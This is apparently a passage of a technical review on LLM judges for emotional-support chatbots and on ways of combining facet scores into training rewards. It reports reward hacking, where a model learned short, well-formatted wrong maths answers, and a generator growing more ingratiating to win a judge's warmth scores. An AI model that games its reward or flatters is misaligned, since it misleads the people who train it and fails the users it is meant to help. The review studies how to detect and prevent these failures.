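A constant excess wouldn't matter if the judge still ranked replies correctly. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a judge gave one model's therapy replies an average of 6.65 where experts gave 5.30, but it put the competing models in the right order. Badawi and colleagues also report consistent rankings for empathy, but they ranked nine chatbots by average score, and averaging over many conversations removes most of the random error. Training requires the judge to rank individual replies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the mean squared error on empathy was 1.18, of which the constant excess explains only 0.41.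 Correcting for it would still leave a typical error of almost 0.9 points on a single reply, although some of that must come from the experts' inconsistency.

Written criteria don't reliably stop AI judges from overrating warm but hollow messages. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score 3,000 chatbot messages. The instructions capped the empathy score at 3 out of 5 for validation that was only for show. Yet in the cases of greatest disagreement, the models gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow messages that a psychologist scored 1 or 2. Agreement among the models was 0.24 on empathy, the lowest for any quality they scored, but 0.80 on whether the person was in crisis.

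This looks much worse than what Kumar and colleagues found, and the choice of replies may explain part of the difference. The supporters in their study were all human, and people vary a lot in how much empathy they put into a message. Replies from modern chatbots are nearly always warm, so a judge scoring them, as it must during training, has to tell real understanding from a good imitation.

Keeman and Keeman blame general models' training, which rewards the models for the same warmth they later have to grade. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also report that Google's model scored replies from its own family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. But it scored about 0.70 points higher across all the replies, so general leniency explains much of that gap.

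Keeman and Keeman then tuned a judge of their own. Six of seven open-weight models failed with the written instructions alone. Some couldn't produce scores in the required format, and others passed nearly everything, as the untuned LLaMA had done on skill. The seventh, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, did reasonably well. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 2,800 examples, whose target scores blended those of the three commercial models, weighted towards whichever model they trusted most on each quality. Agreement with the target rose from 0.64 to 0.75. The tuned judge was still lenient towards hollow warmth, because all three commercial models were too.

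To teach an earlier version of this judge about rare failures, Keeman and Keeman tripled the number of bad examples. Most of those were failures of advice or boundaries, and the judge began to score replies lower on both almost indiscriminately. Muffin's coherence examples were also mostly bad, which could have had the same effect. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison relies on one psychologist, who helped design the scoring, and the company was testing its own product.

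Judges can be lenient on some tasks and harsh on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on essays, general answers and ordinary dialogue, and most of them gave lower scores than the human raters did on six of seven sets of graded criteria. Anyone building a judge therefore has to measure whether it scores too high or too low on each task.

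### When one facet's score affects another's

Separate facet scores are useful only if the judge distinguishes the facets. A warm reply might get a higher coherence score than it deserves because it makes a good impression, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that language models often confuse distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

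People do this too. Experts in Kumar and colleagues' study answered nine questions about one dataset, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted or seen. For eight of the questions, the answers to the others predicted at least 90% of the variation. The questions themselves may be the cause, since it is hard to imagine a reply that makes someone feel validated but not accepted.

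Newer evidence suggests that models are no more prone to the halo effect than trained people. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two model judges scored four qualities of written summaries about as distinctly as experts did, and far more distinctly than crowdworkers did. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score student essays and found no credible evidence of a stronger halo effect than among trained human raters. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect.

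Muffin's judge already works that way. Separate requests cost more and don't necessarily make the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges both ways and reached the same main conclusions.

*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) covers a task closer to emotional support than summaries or essays are. Its judge scores motivational interviewing on how well the counsellor attunes to the person and how well they stay focused on the goal. The two scores were nearly independent. The goal scores were unreliable at first, but became as reliable as the attunement scores once the criteria required the judge to quote the words that justified its score. Quotations also make halo effects easier to spot, because a judge that fails a reply for coherence but quotes words that show its tone has scored the wrong facet.

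### How to check a judge

A useful check of the judge's verdicts needs human labels, because agreement from a second model is weak evidence that they are right. Rao and Callison-Burch compared general models with classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer, a design closer to Muffin's judge. They expected the two types to make different mistakes, but when one of the classifiers was wrong and most confident, the general models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. In *HEART*, too, models agreed with each other more often than with people.

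1. **Label the generator's own replies.** At least two experts should label each reply on every facet without seeing the judge's scores. The sample must include replies that the judge passed, or its misses will stay invisible. It also has to be larger than it might seem. If 10% of replies fail a facet, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 failures, and an estimate that the judge catches 70% of them could be off by 20 percentage points either way.
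2. **Compare the experts with each other.** If they can't agree on a facet, its definition needs work before anyone blames the judge.
3. **Report errors for each facet.** The important figures are the share of bad replies the judge catches and the share of its flags that are correct. The final verdict needs its own test against the experts' overall opinion. If the judge's facet scores rise and fall together more than the experts' do, one facet is probably influencing another.
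4. **Edit some replies and conversations.** *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends pairing edits that shouldn't affect the verdict with small edits that should. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes scored only 0.319 for noticing relevant ones. For Muffin, an obvious test would be to delete the person's request for advice and leave the reply alone. The advice is now unsolicited, so the skill verdict should change.
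5. **Repeat the check after training.** Training changes which replies the generator writes and favours any kind the judge overrates, so the original error rates no longer apply. Experts need to label a new sample from the trained generator.

A judge that runs on another company's servers can also change while the generator stays the same. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of the essay judges, and all five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

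## Combining the facet scores into one reward

Training depends on knowing which replies are better, and three facet scores don't always settle that. Suppose a judge scores two replies from 0 to 1 on each facet. Reply A is kind and tactful but barely addresses what the person said, so it gets 0.9 for empathy, 0.9 for skill and 0.3 for coherence. Reply B is decent in every respect and gets 0.7 for all three. Both average 0.7. Whether they are equally good depends on how far empathy and skill can make up for low coherence, and different rules for combining the scores allow this to different degrees.

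### Six rules

In the formulas below, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the score on facet *k*, *K* is the number of facets (three in the example), and *R* is the aggregated reward.

The strictest rule requires every facet to reach a pass mark *t*:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_k \ge t \text{ for every } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On this view, one serious flaw is enough to fail a reply, and quality above the pass mark adds nothing to the reward. Reply A fails and reply B passes with a pass mark of 0.5, but both fail at 0.75 and both pass at 0.25. The choice of pass mark therefore matters as much as the choice of rule.

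The minimum needs no pass mark:

$$R = \min(r_1, \dots, r_K)$$

If the reward is the lowest facet score, reply A gets 0.3 and reply B gets 0.7. Making A kinder would not raise its reward, because empathy is not its lowest score.

A weighted sum lets the facets compensate for one another at a fixed rate:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k$$

With equal weights of one third, both replies get 0.70. A gain of 0.1 in empathy always cancels a loss of 0.1 in coherence, however incoherent the reply already is. PARTNER's reward is a weighted sum like this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the usual version for rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. Faults have negative weights. A reply that misses a critical criterion can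 recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group several criteria and give credit only if the reply meets them all.

Changing the weights doesn't always make the model favour balanced replies. Suppose a generator can produce three kinds of reply, with scores for empathy and coherence of (0.9, 0.3), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.3, 0.9). The balanced reply never has the highest weighted average, because one of the other two always gets at least 0.6. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on language models that design molecules, calls this problem "implicit sacrifice", where the model maximises an easy property and gives up another.

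Multiplying the scores avoids the problem in this case:

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Multiplying the scores gives the balanced reply 0.30 and the lopsided ones 0.27. Reply A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.34. If each score is the probability that a reply is acceptable on one facet, and the facets are independent, the product is the probability that the reply is acceptable on all of them, so it is a softer form of the all-must-pass rule. *C-MORAL* uses the geometric mean, which is the *K*-th root of the product and ranks replies in the same order.

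*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a similar rule for rewards learned from human comparisons. It converts each reward into the logarithm of a probability and adds the results, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Models trained this way to be both helpful and harmless did substantially better than models trained on the unconverted rewards.

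The harmonic mean also allows some compensation, but at a rising price:

$$R = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 1/r_k}$$

Reply A gets a reward of 0.54 and reply B gets 0.70. If A's coherence score fell from 0.3 to 0.25, even perfect empathy and skill scores couldn't bring its reward back to 0.54.

The last rule makes one score the goal and treats another as a condition. With *m* as the main score, *q* as the score for the condition and *λ* as the size of the penalty, it is:

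$$R = m - \lambda (1 - q)$$

If the main score is the average of empathy and skill, and coherence is the condition, the two replies tie again at 0.55 when the penalty *λ* is 0.5. Reply A scores higher with a smaller penalty, and reply B with a larger one.

The table compares the rules on both replies. Its last two columns show how much A would gain from an extra 0.1 on one facet.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | A gains from coherence +0.1 | A gains from empathy +0.1 |
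|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass (mark 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Weighted sum (equal weights) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.081 | 0.027 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| Main score with penalty (*λ* = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In practice, the choice may matter less than these numbers suggest. *Self-Harmony* (2025) compared a sum with a product when training a model on mathematics. Final performance was similar, and the model learned only slightly faster with the product early in training. But the comparison gave each part of the sum the same proportional influence as in the product, which removes much of the difference between the rules.

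### Errors on the weakest facet

The last two columns also show what a judge's mistake would do, because training can't tell a wrong score from a real difference. For small changes, the sensitivity of the harmonic mean *H* to one facet is:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial r_k} = \frac{H^2}{K r_k^2}$$

For reply A, the harmonic mean's sensitivity is 1.08 to coherence and 0.12 to empathy or skill. The sensitivity to coherence, the weakest facet, is nine times as high because the ratio between the sensitivities is the square of the ratio between the scores (0.9 to 0.3).

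A one-point change in any facet score moves the plain average by about 0.33 points, and independent errors in the scores partly cancel. If the judge's errors are independent and equally large on all three facets, A's harmonic mean is about 1.9 times as noisy as its average.

In this example the reward depends mostly on coherence, which models may judge poorly, given Gemini's weak result on relevance in Kumar and colleagues' study. If the judge gave A 0.5 for coherence instead of 0.3, A's harmonic mean would rise to 0.71, above B's. An error of that size is about one point on a five-point scale, close to the typical error on empathy for one of the models in Badawi and colleagues' study.

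Taking the minimum also tends to underrate replies, because the lowest of the three scores is often just the one with the largest downward error. Reply B deserves 0.7 on all three facets, but with random errors of nearly a point, its minimum would average only about 0.5.

A rule that concentrates on the weakest facet is still useful if the judge scores that facet accurately, because it directs training at the reply's worst problem. The case for the rule depends on the judge's accuracy on each facet, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

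### Muffin's all-must-pass rule

Muffin's judge assigns each reply a class on each facet instead of a score, and Wang and colleagues label a reply unhelpful if it fails on any facet. For the chatbot BlenderBot-Joint, the judge passed 80.6% of replies on empathy, 88.9% on skill and 80.7% on coherence, and 61.5% on all three. If failures on different facets were independent, 57.8% would pass all three, which is the product of the three rates.

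The extra 3.7 points mean that failures coincide slightly more often than they would by chance. The gap is 5 to 8 points for the other four chatbots in the study. Some replies may really be bad in several ways, but overlapping facet definitions or errors that the judge repeats across facets would produce the same pattern.

An all-must-pass rule also becomes stricter with each added facet. If replies passed each facet 90% of the time, independently, 73% would pass three facets and only 35% would pass ten. A long list of criteria would leave few replies to use as good examples.

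Three pass-or-fail verdicts can combine in eight ways, and seven of them produce the same label, "unhelpful". A reply that is cold, pushy and incoherent therefore gets the same label as a kind, relevant one that includes a warning. Muffin's training compares only replies with different labels, so the model isn't taught that the second reply is better.

To check whether three facets are better than one, Wang and colleagues also trained BlenderBot-Joint on the verdicts for each facet alone. They then measured how closely its replies resembled those of the human supporters:

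| Measure | Base model | All three facets | Empathy only | Skill only | Coherence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 18.77 | 20.59 | 19.58 | 18.68 | 20.04 |
| BLEU-2 | 7.54 | 8.38 | 8.06 | 7.51 | 8.10 |
| BLEU-3 | 3.79 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 3.81 | 4.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 2.15 | 2.54 | 2.33 | 2.19 | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 17.72 | 18.35 | 18.46 | 17.98 | 18.24 |
| METEOR | 7.59 | 8.18 | 7.87 | 7.67 | 7.95 |
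| CIDEr | 17.38 | 19.12 | 19.61 | 17.84 | 18.07 |
| Extreme | 50.96 | 51.46 | 51.43 | 50.98 | 51.31 |

The BLEU measures count shared sequences of one to four words, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence two replies have in common. METEOR also matches variants of a word, and CIDEr gives rarer phrases more weight. Extreme compares numerical representations of the words' meanings.

The full method, which uses all three facets, came first on six measures, but empathy alone beat it on ROUGE-L and CIDEr and practically matched it on Extreme. Skill alone fell slightly below the base model on BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. These results don't fully support either of Wang and colleagues' conclusions, that using a single facet gives worse results than using all three and that every single-facet version still beats the base model.

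Their explanation for the poor result on skill conflicts with their figures. They write that skill has the lowest percentage of acceptable replies, but at 88.9% it has the highest. They may have meant the lowest percentage of *unhelpful* replies. That would make sense, because training on skill alone would then have few bad examples to contrast with good ones. When the chatbot wrote ten replies to each message, the judge failed about 9% of them on skill and about 20% on each of the other facets. If these failures were independent, 37% of the sets of ten would contain no failure on skill, compared with roughly 10% for empathy or coherence.

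A more basic limitation of the ablation is that all eight measures score a reply by its similarity to one human reply. A reply such as "Have you tried meditation?" could be useful and still share no words with that reference. Wang and colleagues report neither human ratings nor the judge's verdicts for the single-facet versions, so their results don't show whether three facets prevent more unhelpful replies than one does.

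### PERM: a harmonic mean with a penalty

A different team, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, combined the last two of the six rules. They started from a psychological theory, the Empathy Cycle, in which empathy has three stages: the supporter understands the person, the supporter expresses that understanding, and the person feels understood. The generator first writes an analysis of the person's situation and then a reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, gives three scores from 1 to 5:

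- Resonation: how accurately and deeply the analysis captures the person's feelings and their causes.
- Expression: how natural, warm and well suited to the person the wording is.
- Reception: how the person would probably feel on reading the reply.

The judge then scores the reply as a bystander would, ignoring emotion. It gives up to 20 points each for useful content, clarity, concision, objectivity and accuracy. After rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1, the reward is:

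$$R = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} - 0.5\,(1 - r_{\text{bys}})$$

A separate penalty discourages very long replies. Warmth can't easily offset poor resonation, but concision can offset poor accuracy because the bystander score is a plain sum.

Two of the instructions conflict. To score above 3 for reception, a reply has to address a need the person hasn't stated, but the bystander's objectivity criterion lowers the score for assumptions about the person's emotions or intentions.

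Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples and tested it on EQ-Bench3, where a language model marks how well another handles difficult social situations. The overall score, out of 100, rose from 60.1 to 66.6. Training on a general-purpose reward model, which gives one score without separate facets, raised it to 62.3. The team also removed each part of the reward in turn (the first seven rows are out of 20):

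| Measure | Full reward | No resonation | No expression | No reception | No bystander penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 13.8 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Emotional reasoning | 14.0 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Empathy shown | 14.3 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Warmth | 12.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| Human-likeness | 12.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Practical emotional intelligence | 13.4 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
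| Social dexterity | 11.3 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| Overall | 66.6 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 64.9 |

Without the penalty, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 while the overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9. The largest loss was in practical emotional intelligence, which measures whether a reply balances understanding with useful guidance. The bystander score also declined during training, as the generator's replies became more ingratiating. One would expect this if warmth is the easiest way to raise the judge's score.

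The size of the penalty made little difference. The overall score was 66.2 with a *λ* of 0.1, 66.6 with 0.5 and 66.4 with 1.0, even though the ranking of replies A and B would reverse within that range.

Removing resonation did by far the most damage. Removing expression hardly mattered, possibly because of a mismatch between the formula and the published prompt. The formula applies the expression score to the reply, but the prompt has a slot for the analysis and instructs the judge to evaluate that. If the team used this prompt in training, the judge was scoring the style of a text the person never sees. The mismatch may only be a copying mistake in the paper. The paper's discussion of this ablation also mistakenly states that removing expression lowered warmth to 11.7. The table gives 12.1 for that version and 11.7 for the one without reception.

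Most of these differences are too small to be certain about. When Huang and colleagues tested PERM on the same benchmark, its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.6 points across three random seeds, depending on the judge. The 4.3-point drop without resonation is probably real, but the 1.7-point drop without the penalty could be partly due to chance. None of the ablations replaces the harmonic mean with an ordinary average, so they give no evidence that the harmonic mean itself helps.

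In the user study, 68 participants chose between pairs of replies. They preferred PERM to the untrained model for empathy in 62.5% of choices on everyday situations, plus or minus about 10 points, and in 68.8% on the harder EQ-Bench3 situations. Against the model trained on the general-purpose reward, PERM did no better than chance on empathy in everyday situations (50.0%), but participants preferred it in 72.2% of choices on overall emotional intelligence in the harder ones. The abstract claims a 70% preference, which is higher than most of the individual results.

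#### What happens to a zero

A harmonic mean divides by each score, so it is undefined if any score is 0. The usual solutions are to set the result to 0 or to add a small constant to every score. Wang, Zheng and colleagues write that they rescale the judge's scores from a range of 1 to 5 to a range of 0 to 1, but they don't give the formula or explain how they handle a zero.

Subtracting 1 from each score and dividing by 4 would turn every score of 1 into a zero. If the harmonic mean then became 0, a reply with scores of 5, 5 and 1 would get the same reward as one with 1, 1 and 1, so the generator would get no reward for improving on only two of the three facets. Dividing each score by 5 would avoid this problem, since the lowest possible value would be 0.2.

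The choice of conversion also affects replies without any zeros. Dividing by 5 gives a reply with scores of 4, 4 and 2 the same harmonic mean, 0.60, as a reply with scores of 3, 3 and 3. The other conversion gives 0.45 to the first and 0.50 to the second, so the choice can determine which reply training favours.

### Weights that change during training

All the rules so far stay the same throughout training, and a fixed weighted sum can go wrong even when every part of it is worth rewarding. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model equally for answering mathematics problems correctly, using the right format and keeping to a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to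 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. As correct answers became rare, it had fewer examples to help it recover.

This is a form of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching rise in real quality. Here each score was accurate, and the problem came from adding them up. In emotional support, the equivalent would be a generator that quickly learns stock sympathy and is then under little pressure to learn anything harder.

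Yuan and colleagues propose recalculating the weights at regular intervals:

$$w_k = K \cdot \frac{U_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} U_j}$$

*U<sub>k</sub>* is larger for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive ones. Adaptive weights did worse on the easier qualities, with format scoring 70.2, compared with 94.4 for fixed weights. Both methods improved a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights and to 18.6% with adaptive ones.

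The method would be riskier with a judge of empathy. It can't distinguish a facet that the judge scores harshly or erratically from one on which the generator needs more training, so it would raise the weight of either. Yuan and colleagues also report gains with learned reward models, whose scores contain errors, but they don't test what happens when one score is much less reliable than the rest.

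Huang and colleagues change the weights for a different reason, to follow the person's needs as the conversation develops. Their method, CARE, has a separate 8-billion-parameter model that reads the conversation before each reply and writes a rubric for it. The rubric gives a weight *w<sub>d</sub>* to cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, with the weights adding up to 1, and lists criteria for each. A judge scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is:

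$$R = \sum_{d} w_d \cdot \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} s_{d,i}$$

Here *n<sub>d</sub>* is the number of criteria for facet *d*, and *s<sub>d,i</sub>* is the score on criterion *i*. All candidate replies to the same message share a rubric, so the generator can't earn a higher reward by writing a reply that gets an easier rubric.

The rubric model learns in two stages. It first learns to imitate 1,500 rubrics that another language model wrote with access to the original supporter's reply. It then trains on pairs of replies labelled with people's preferences, and earns a reward when its rubric scores the preferred reply higher. It earns a smaller bonus for giving the most weight to the facet that the preferred reply used most.

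In one published example, a person is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who doesn't respond. The rubric gives proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and affective 0.25. The judge's scores for the reply average 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5 on these facets, which gives a weighted reward of 3.25. Equal weights would have given 3.17. The weighted and equal-weight rewards also differ by less than 0.1 in the other two published examples.

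It is therefore surprising how much the weights matter in the ablation. Huang and colleagues trained generators with different versions of the reward and scored them on SentientBench, where a generator talks with simulated users whose emotions change during the conversation:

| Reward | SentientBench score |
|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 |
| Equal weights, changing criteria | 64.2 |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 |
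| Rubric model without the preference stage | 28.2 |
| Reward model that gives a single score | 22.9 |

One possible explanation is that training depends on differences between replies to the same message. Small changes in the weights can reverse the order of two replies with close scores, as they would with A and B. If the three scores were for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, the leaking-pipe weights would give A 0.63 and leave B at 0.70. The weights from an example about a relationship conflict (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25) would give A 0.75.

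Changing the weights may contribute less to the gain than the method's rationale suggests. The training conversations last only eight turns, and on average affective empathy has the largest weight until about the eighth, when cognitive empathy overtakes it. The weights also vary with the person's emotion, but Huang and colleagues don't test fixed, unequal weights, a comparison that would show how much of the gain comes from changing them.

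Testing the rubrics directly gives a more modest result. On 166 pairs of replies that the rubric model hadn't seen, its rubrics gave the higher score to the reply people preferred in 59.4% of cases, tied in 11.5% and gave the higher score to the other reply in 29.1%. Before training, that first figure was 49.3%. With so few pairs, the 59.4% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The preference stage mainly broke ties and hardly changed the share of wrong choices. After the first stage alone, the rubrics were right in 47.6% of cases, tied in 24.1% and wrong in 28.3%. Yet adding the preference stage raised the SentientBench score from 28.2 to 91.4. The model can't learn from ties, which may explain part of the rise. The simulated users may also reward the same qualities as the rubrics. Annotators with a background in psychology preferred CARE's replies to those of two earlier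 methods, but they didn't see replies from the ablated versions.

### Comparing replies without a single number

CARE still requires a decision about how to weigh comfort against practical help. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids such decisions by ranking one reply above another only if the first is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. This method would rank neither A nor B above the other.

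Suppose three replies pass or fail on empathy, skill and coherence. The first passes empathy and skill, the second passes only coherence, and the third passes only empathy. An all-must-pass rule gives all three a 0. Counting passes puts the first on top and treats the other two as equal. Under Pareto dominance, the first beats the third and the second remains unranked. Training then raises the probability of the first reply relative to the third:

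$$P(1 \text{ above } 3) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_3}}$$

Each *s* measures how much more probable the reply has become than under a fixed reference model. The second reply doesn't affect this comparison.

The team tested the method on programming and on following instructions, where software checks each requirement. One task shows how an average can hide a persistent failure. A program had to label the numbers from 1 to 60 differently depending on whether they were multiples of 3, of 11 or of both, and only 33 is a multiple of both. The reward was the share of numbers labelled correctly. Partway through training, that share averaged 98%, but the probability of getting 33 right was 0.03%.

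A model trained with Pareto comparisons met every requirement in 61.3% of its replies to instructions with one to five requirements. Training on the share of requirements met gave 57.1%, and training on an all-must-pass reward gave 56.4%. With the all-must-pass reward, the model also learns nothing from a group of replies if none of them meets every requirement. This matters less for Muffin, because its judge passes most replies.

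Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns nothing from a group in which no reply dominates another. A judge's errors would create a second problem, which they largely avoid by using software checks. One wrong verdict can make two comparable replies incomparable, or make one reply appear to dominate another that is just as good. Each additional facet gives the judge another chance to make such an error.

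For emotional support, Liu, Hu and colleagues selected the training pairs for *ESCRAG-R1* with a stricter form of Pareto dominance. But the model they trained on those pairs gives every reply a single score, including replies like A and B, for which the pairs contain no direct comparison. How it ranks them therefore depends on what it generalised from the clear cases.

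## Fine-tuning on replies the judge has sorted

The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to have the judge sort a batch of replies once, then fine-tune the generator on them. Muffin, by Wang and colleagues, has the judge sort ten of the chatbot's own replies to each training message, then trains the chatbot to favour the ones that pass.

### Collecting ten replies

Chatbots can choose replies by beam search, which builds several partial replies in parallel. At each step, it extends each one with every possible next word and keeps the most probable results. Most of these usually share an opening, so the finished replies are nearly identical. The judge would tend to give ten such replies the same label, leaving no contrasting examples for fine-tuning.

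Muffin therefore uses a variant that Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Diverse Beam Search*. This variant divides the partial replies into groups and, in its simplest form, lowers a word's log-probability each time an earlier group has used that word at the same point. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and three groups have opened with "I". For the fourth group, the log-probability of "I" falls by 1.5, so the search scores the word at 22% of its original probability.

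Muffin uses ten groups of one reply each, the setting that explores most widely. The first group takes the most probable word every time, while the tenth is penalized for resembling the other nine. This gives the judge some variety, but a few of the ten may be replies the chatbot would rarely give in normal use. Vijayakumar and colleagues also found that too strong a penalty leads to ungrammatical text.

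### The contrastive loss

Muffin compares replies by their length-normalised log-probability:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Wang and colleagues set *α* to 1, which makes *f* the average log-probability per word. A value of -1.10 corresponds to a typical word probability of 0.33, and -1.50 to 0.22. Without this averaging, longer replies would score lower merely because each extra word reduces the reply's total probability.

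The loss then compares every reply with every other reply to the same message:

$$L_{\text{cl}} = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \max\bigl(0,\; -(l_i - l_j)\,(f(y_i) - f(y_j) + \lambda)\bigr)$$

Here *K* is the number of replies, not facets, and *l* is 1 for a passing reply and 0 for a failing one. The margin *λ* is 0.01.

Suppose a message has only three replies. Two pass, with values of -1.20 and -1.50, and one fails, at -1.10. The chatbot currently prefers the failing reply. The sum covers both orders of each pair:

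| Reply *i* | Reply *j* | Term |
|---|---|---|
| passes, -1.20 | fails, -1.10 | 0.10 - 0.01 = 0.09 |
| fails, -1.10 | passes, -1.20 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| passes, -1.50 | fails, -1.10 | 0.40 - 0.01 = 0.39 |
| fails, -1.10 | passes, -1.50 | 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41 |
| passes | passes | 0 in both orders |

The first pair contributes 0.20 and the second 0.80. Dividing the total by 2*K*, which is 6, gives a loss of about 0.17.

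The margin works in opposite directions in the two orders. When the failing reply comes first, the term reaches zero only once the passing reply leads by 0.01, but when the passing reply comes first, the term reaches zero while the failing reply still leads by 0.01. If the failing reply leads by more than 0.01, the two margins cancel, so each pair in the example contributes exactly twice its gap. Within 0.01 of a tie, only one of the two terms is active, and the push towards the passing reply is half as strong.

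The margin in a ranking loss normally sets only how far the better reply must score above the worse one. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a very similar loss to train models that summarise news articles, but it counted each pair once and made the margin larger for summaries further apart in rank. *BRIDO* (2025), a later version, can also scale the margin to the difference in scores. Muffin's pass-or-fail labels don't contain that information. The odd margin in Muffin's formula may be a mistake, but at 0.01 it has little effect. Counting each pair once with the usual margin, and dividing by 3, would also give about 0.17.

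If all the replies to a message pass, or all fail, every label difference is zero and so is the contrastive loss. The chatbot therefore learns nothing from this loss about a message when all ten of its replies fail, which is arguably where it needs the most help. Messages with an even mix of passes and failures have the most influence because they produce the most pairs. Five passes and five failures make 25 pairs, while nine passes and one failure make nine.

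Muffin adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the human supporter's reply, *y*\*:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log P(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The total loss is *L*<sub>cl</sub> + *L*<sub>gen</sub>. *L*<sub>gen</sub> is necessary because the contrastive loss depends only on differences between replies. A chatbot could reduce the contrastive loss to zero by putting all ten replies in the right order, even if it made every one of them extremely improbable. When Liu and colleagues trained a summariser on the contrastive loss alone, it could still rank summaries but no longer write them.

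They got their best summaries with a weight of 100 on the contrastive loss. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was 44.3 without that loss, 46.0 at a weight of 1, 47.8 at 100 and 46.8 at 1,000. These weights don't carry over directly to Muffin, because its formula divides the sum by 2*K*, but the differences in score suggest that the balance is worth testing. Wang and colleagues report results only for equal weights. They trained for a single pass through the data because the loss had levelled off by then.

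### Better order, much the same replies

The contrastive loss for a pair of replies falls to zero once the passing reply's average log-probability per word is just 0.01 higher than the failing reply's. Suppose both replies are 20 words long, and the passing one averages -1.20 per word while the failing one averages -1.10. The failing reply is then about 7.4 times as probable as the passing one. By the time the loss reaches zero, the passing reply is about 1.2 times as probable as the failing one.

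A chatbot that always gives the more probable of the two replies would now switch to the passing one. If it instead chose between them at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it would still give the failing reply 45% of the time, down from 88%.

Wang and colleagues report results that partly fit this account. They had the judge score the one reply each chatbot would normally give and, separately, ten replies from diverse beam search. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed before and after training. It also includes KEMI, a chatbot that draws on outside knowledge, and TransESC, which tracks changes in the person's emotions.

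| Chatbot | One reply | Ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 64.83 → 71.26 | 64.51 → 73.78 |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 61.48 → 64.76 | 63.30 → 66.54 |
| TransESC | 63.24 → 66.02 | 41.21 → 41.43 |
| KEMI | 70.90 → 72.33 | 66.23 → 66.47 |
| MultiESC | 70.00 → 72.38 | 60.83 → 60.87 |

For MultiESC, training raised the pass rate by 2.4 points for the single reply and by 0.04 points across the ten replies. Wang and colleagues explain that the loss makes helpful replies more probable without removing many unhelpful ones, so training helps when the chatbot gives only its most probable reply. The results for KEMI and TransESC look similar.

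The explanation doesn't fit the other two chatbots. BlenderBot gained more across ten replies (9.3 points) than on one (6.4), so training must have changed which replies it produced as well as their order. Wang and colleagues don't say why the same loss had different effects.

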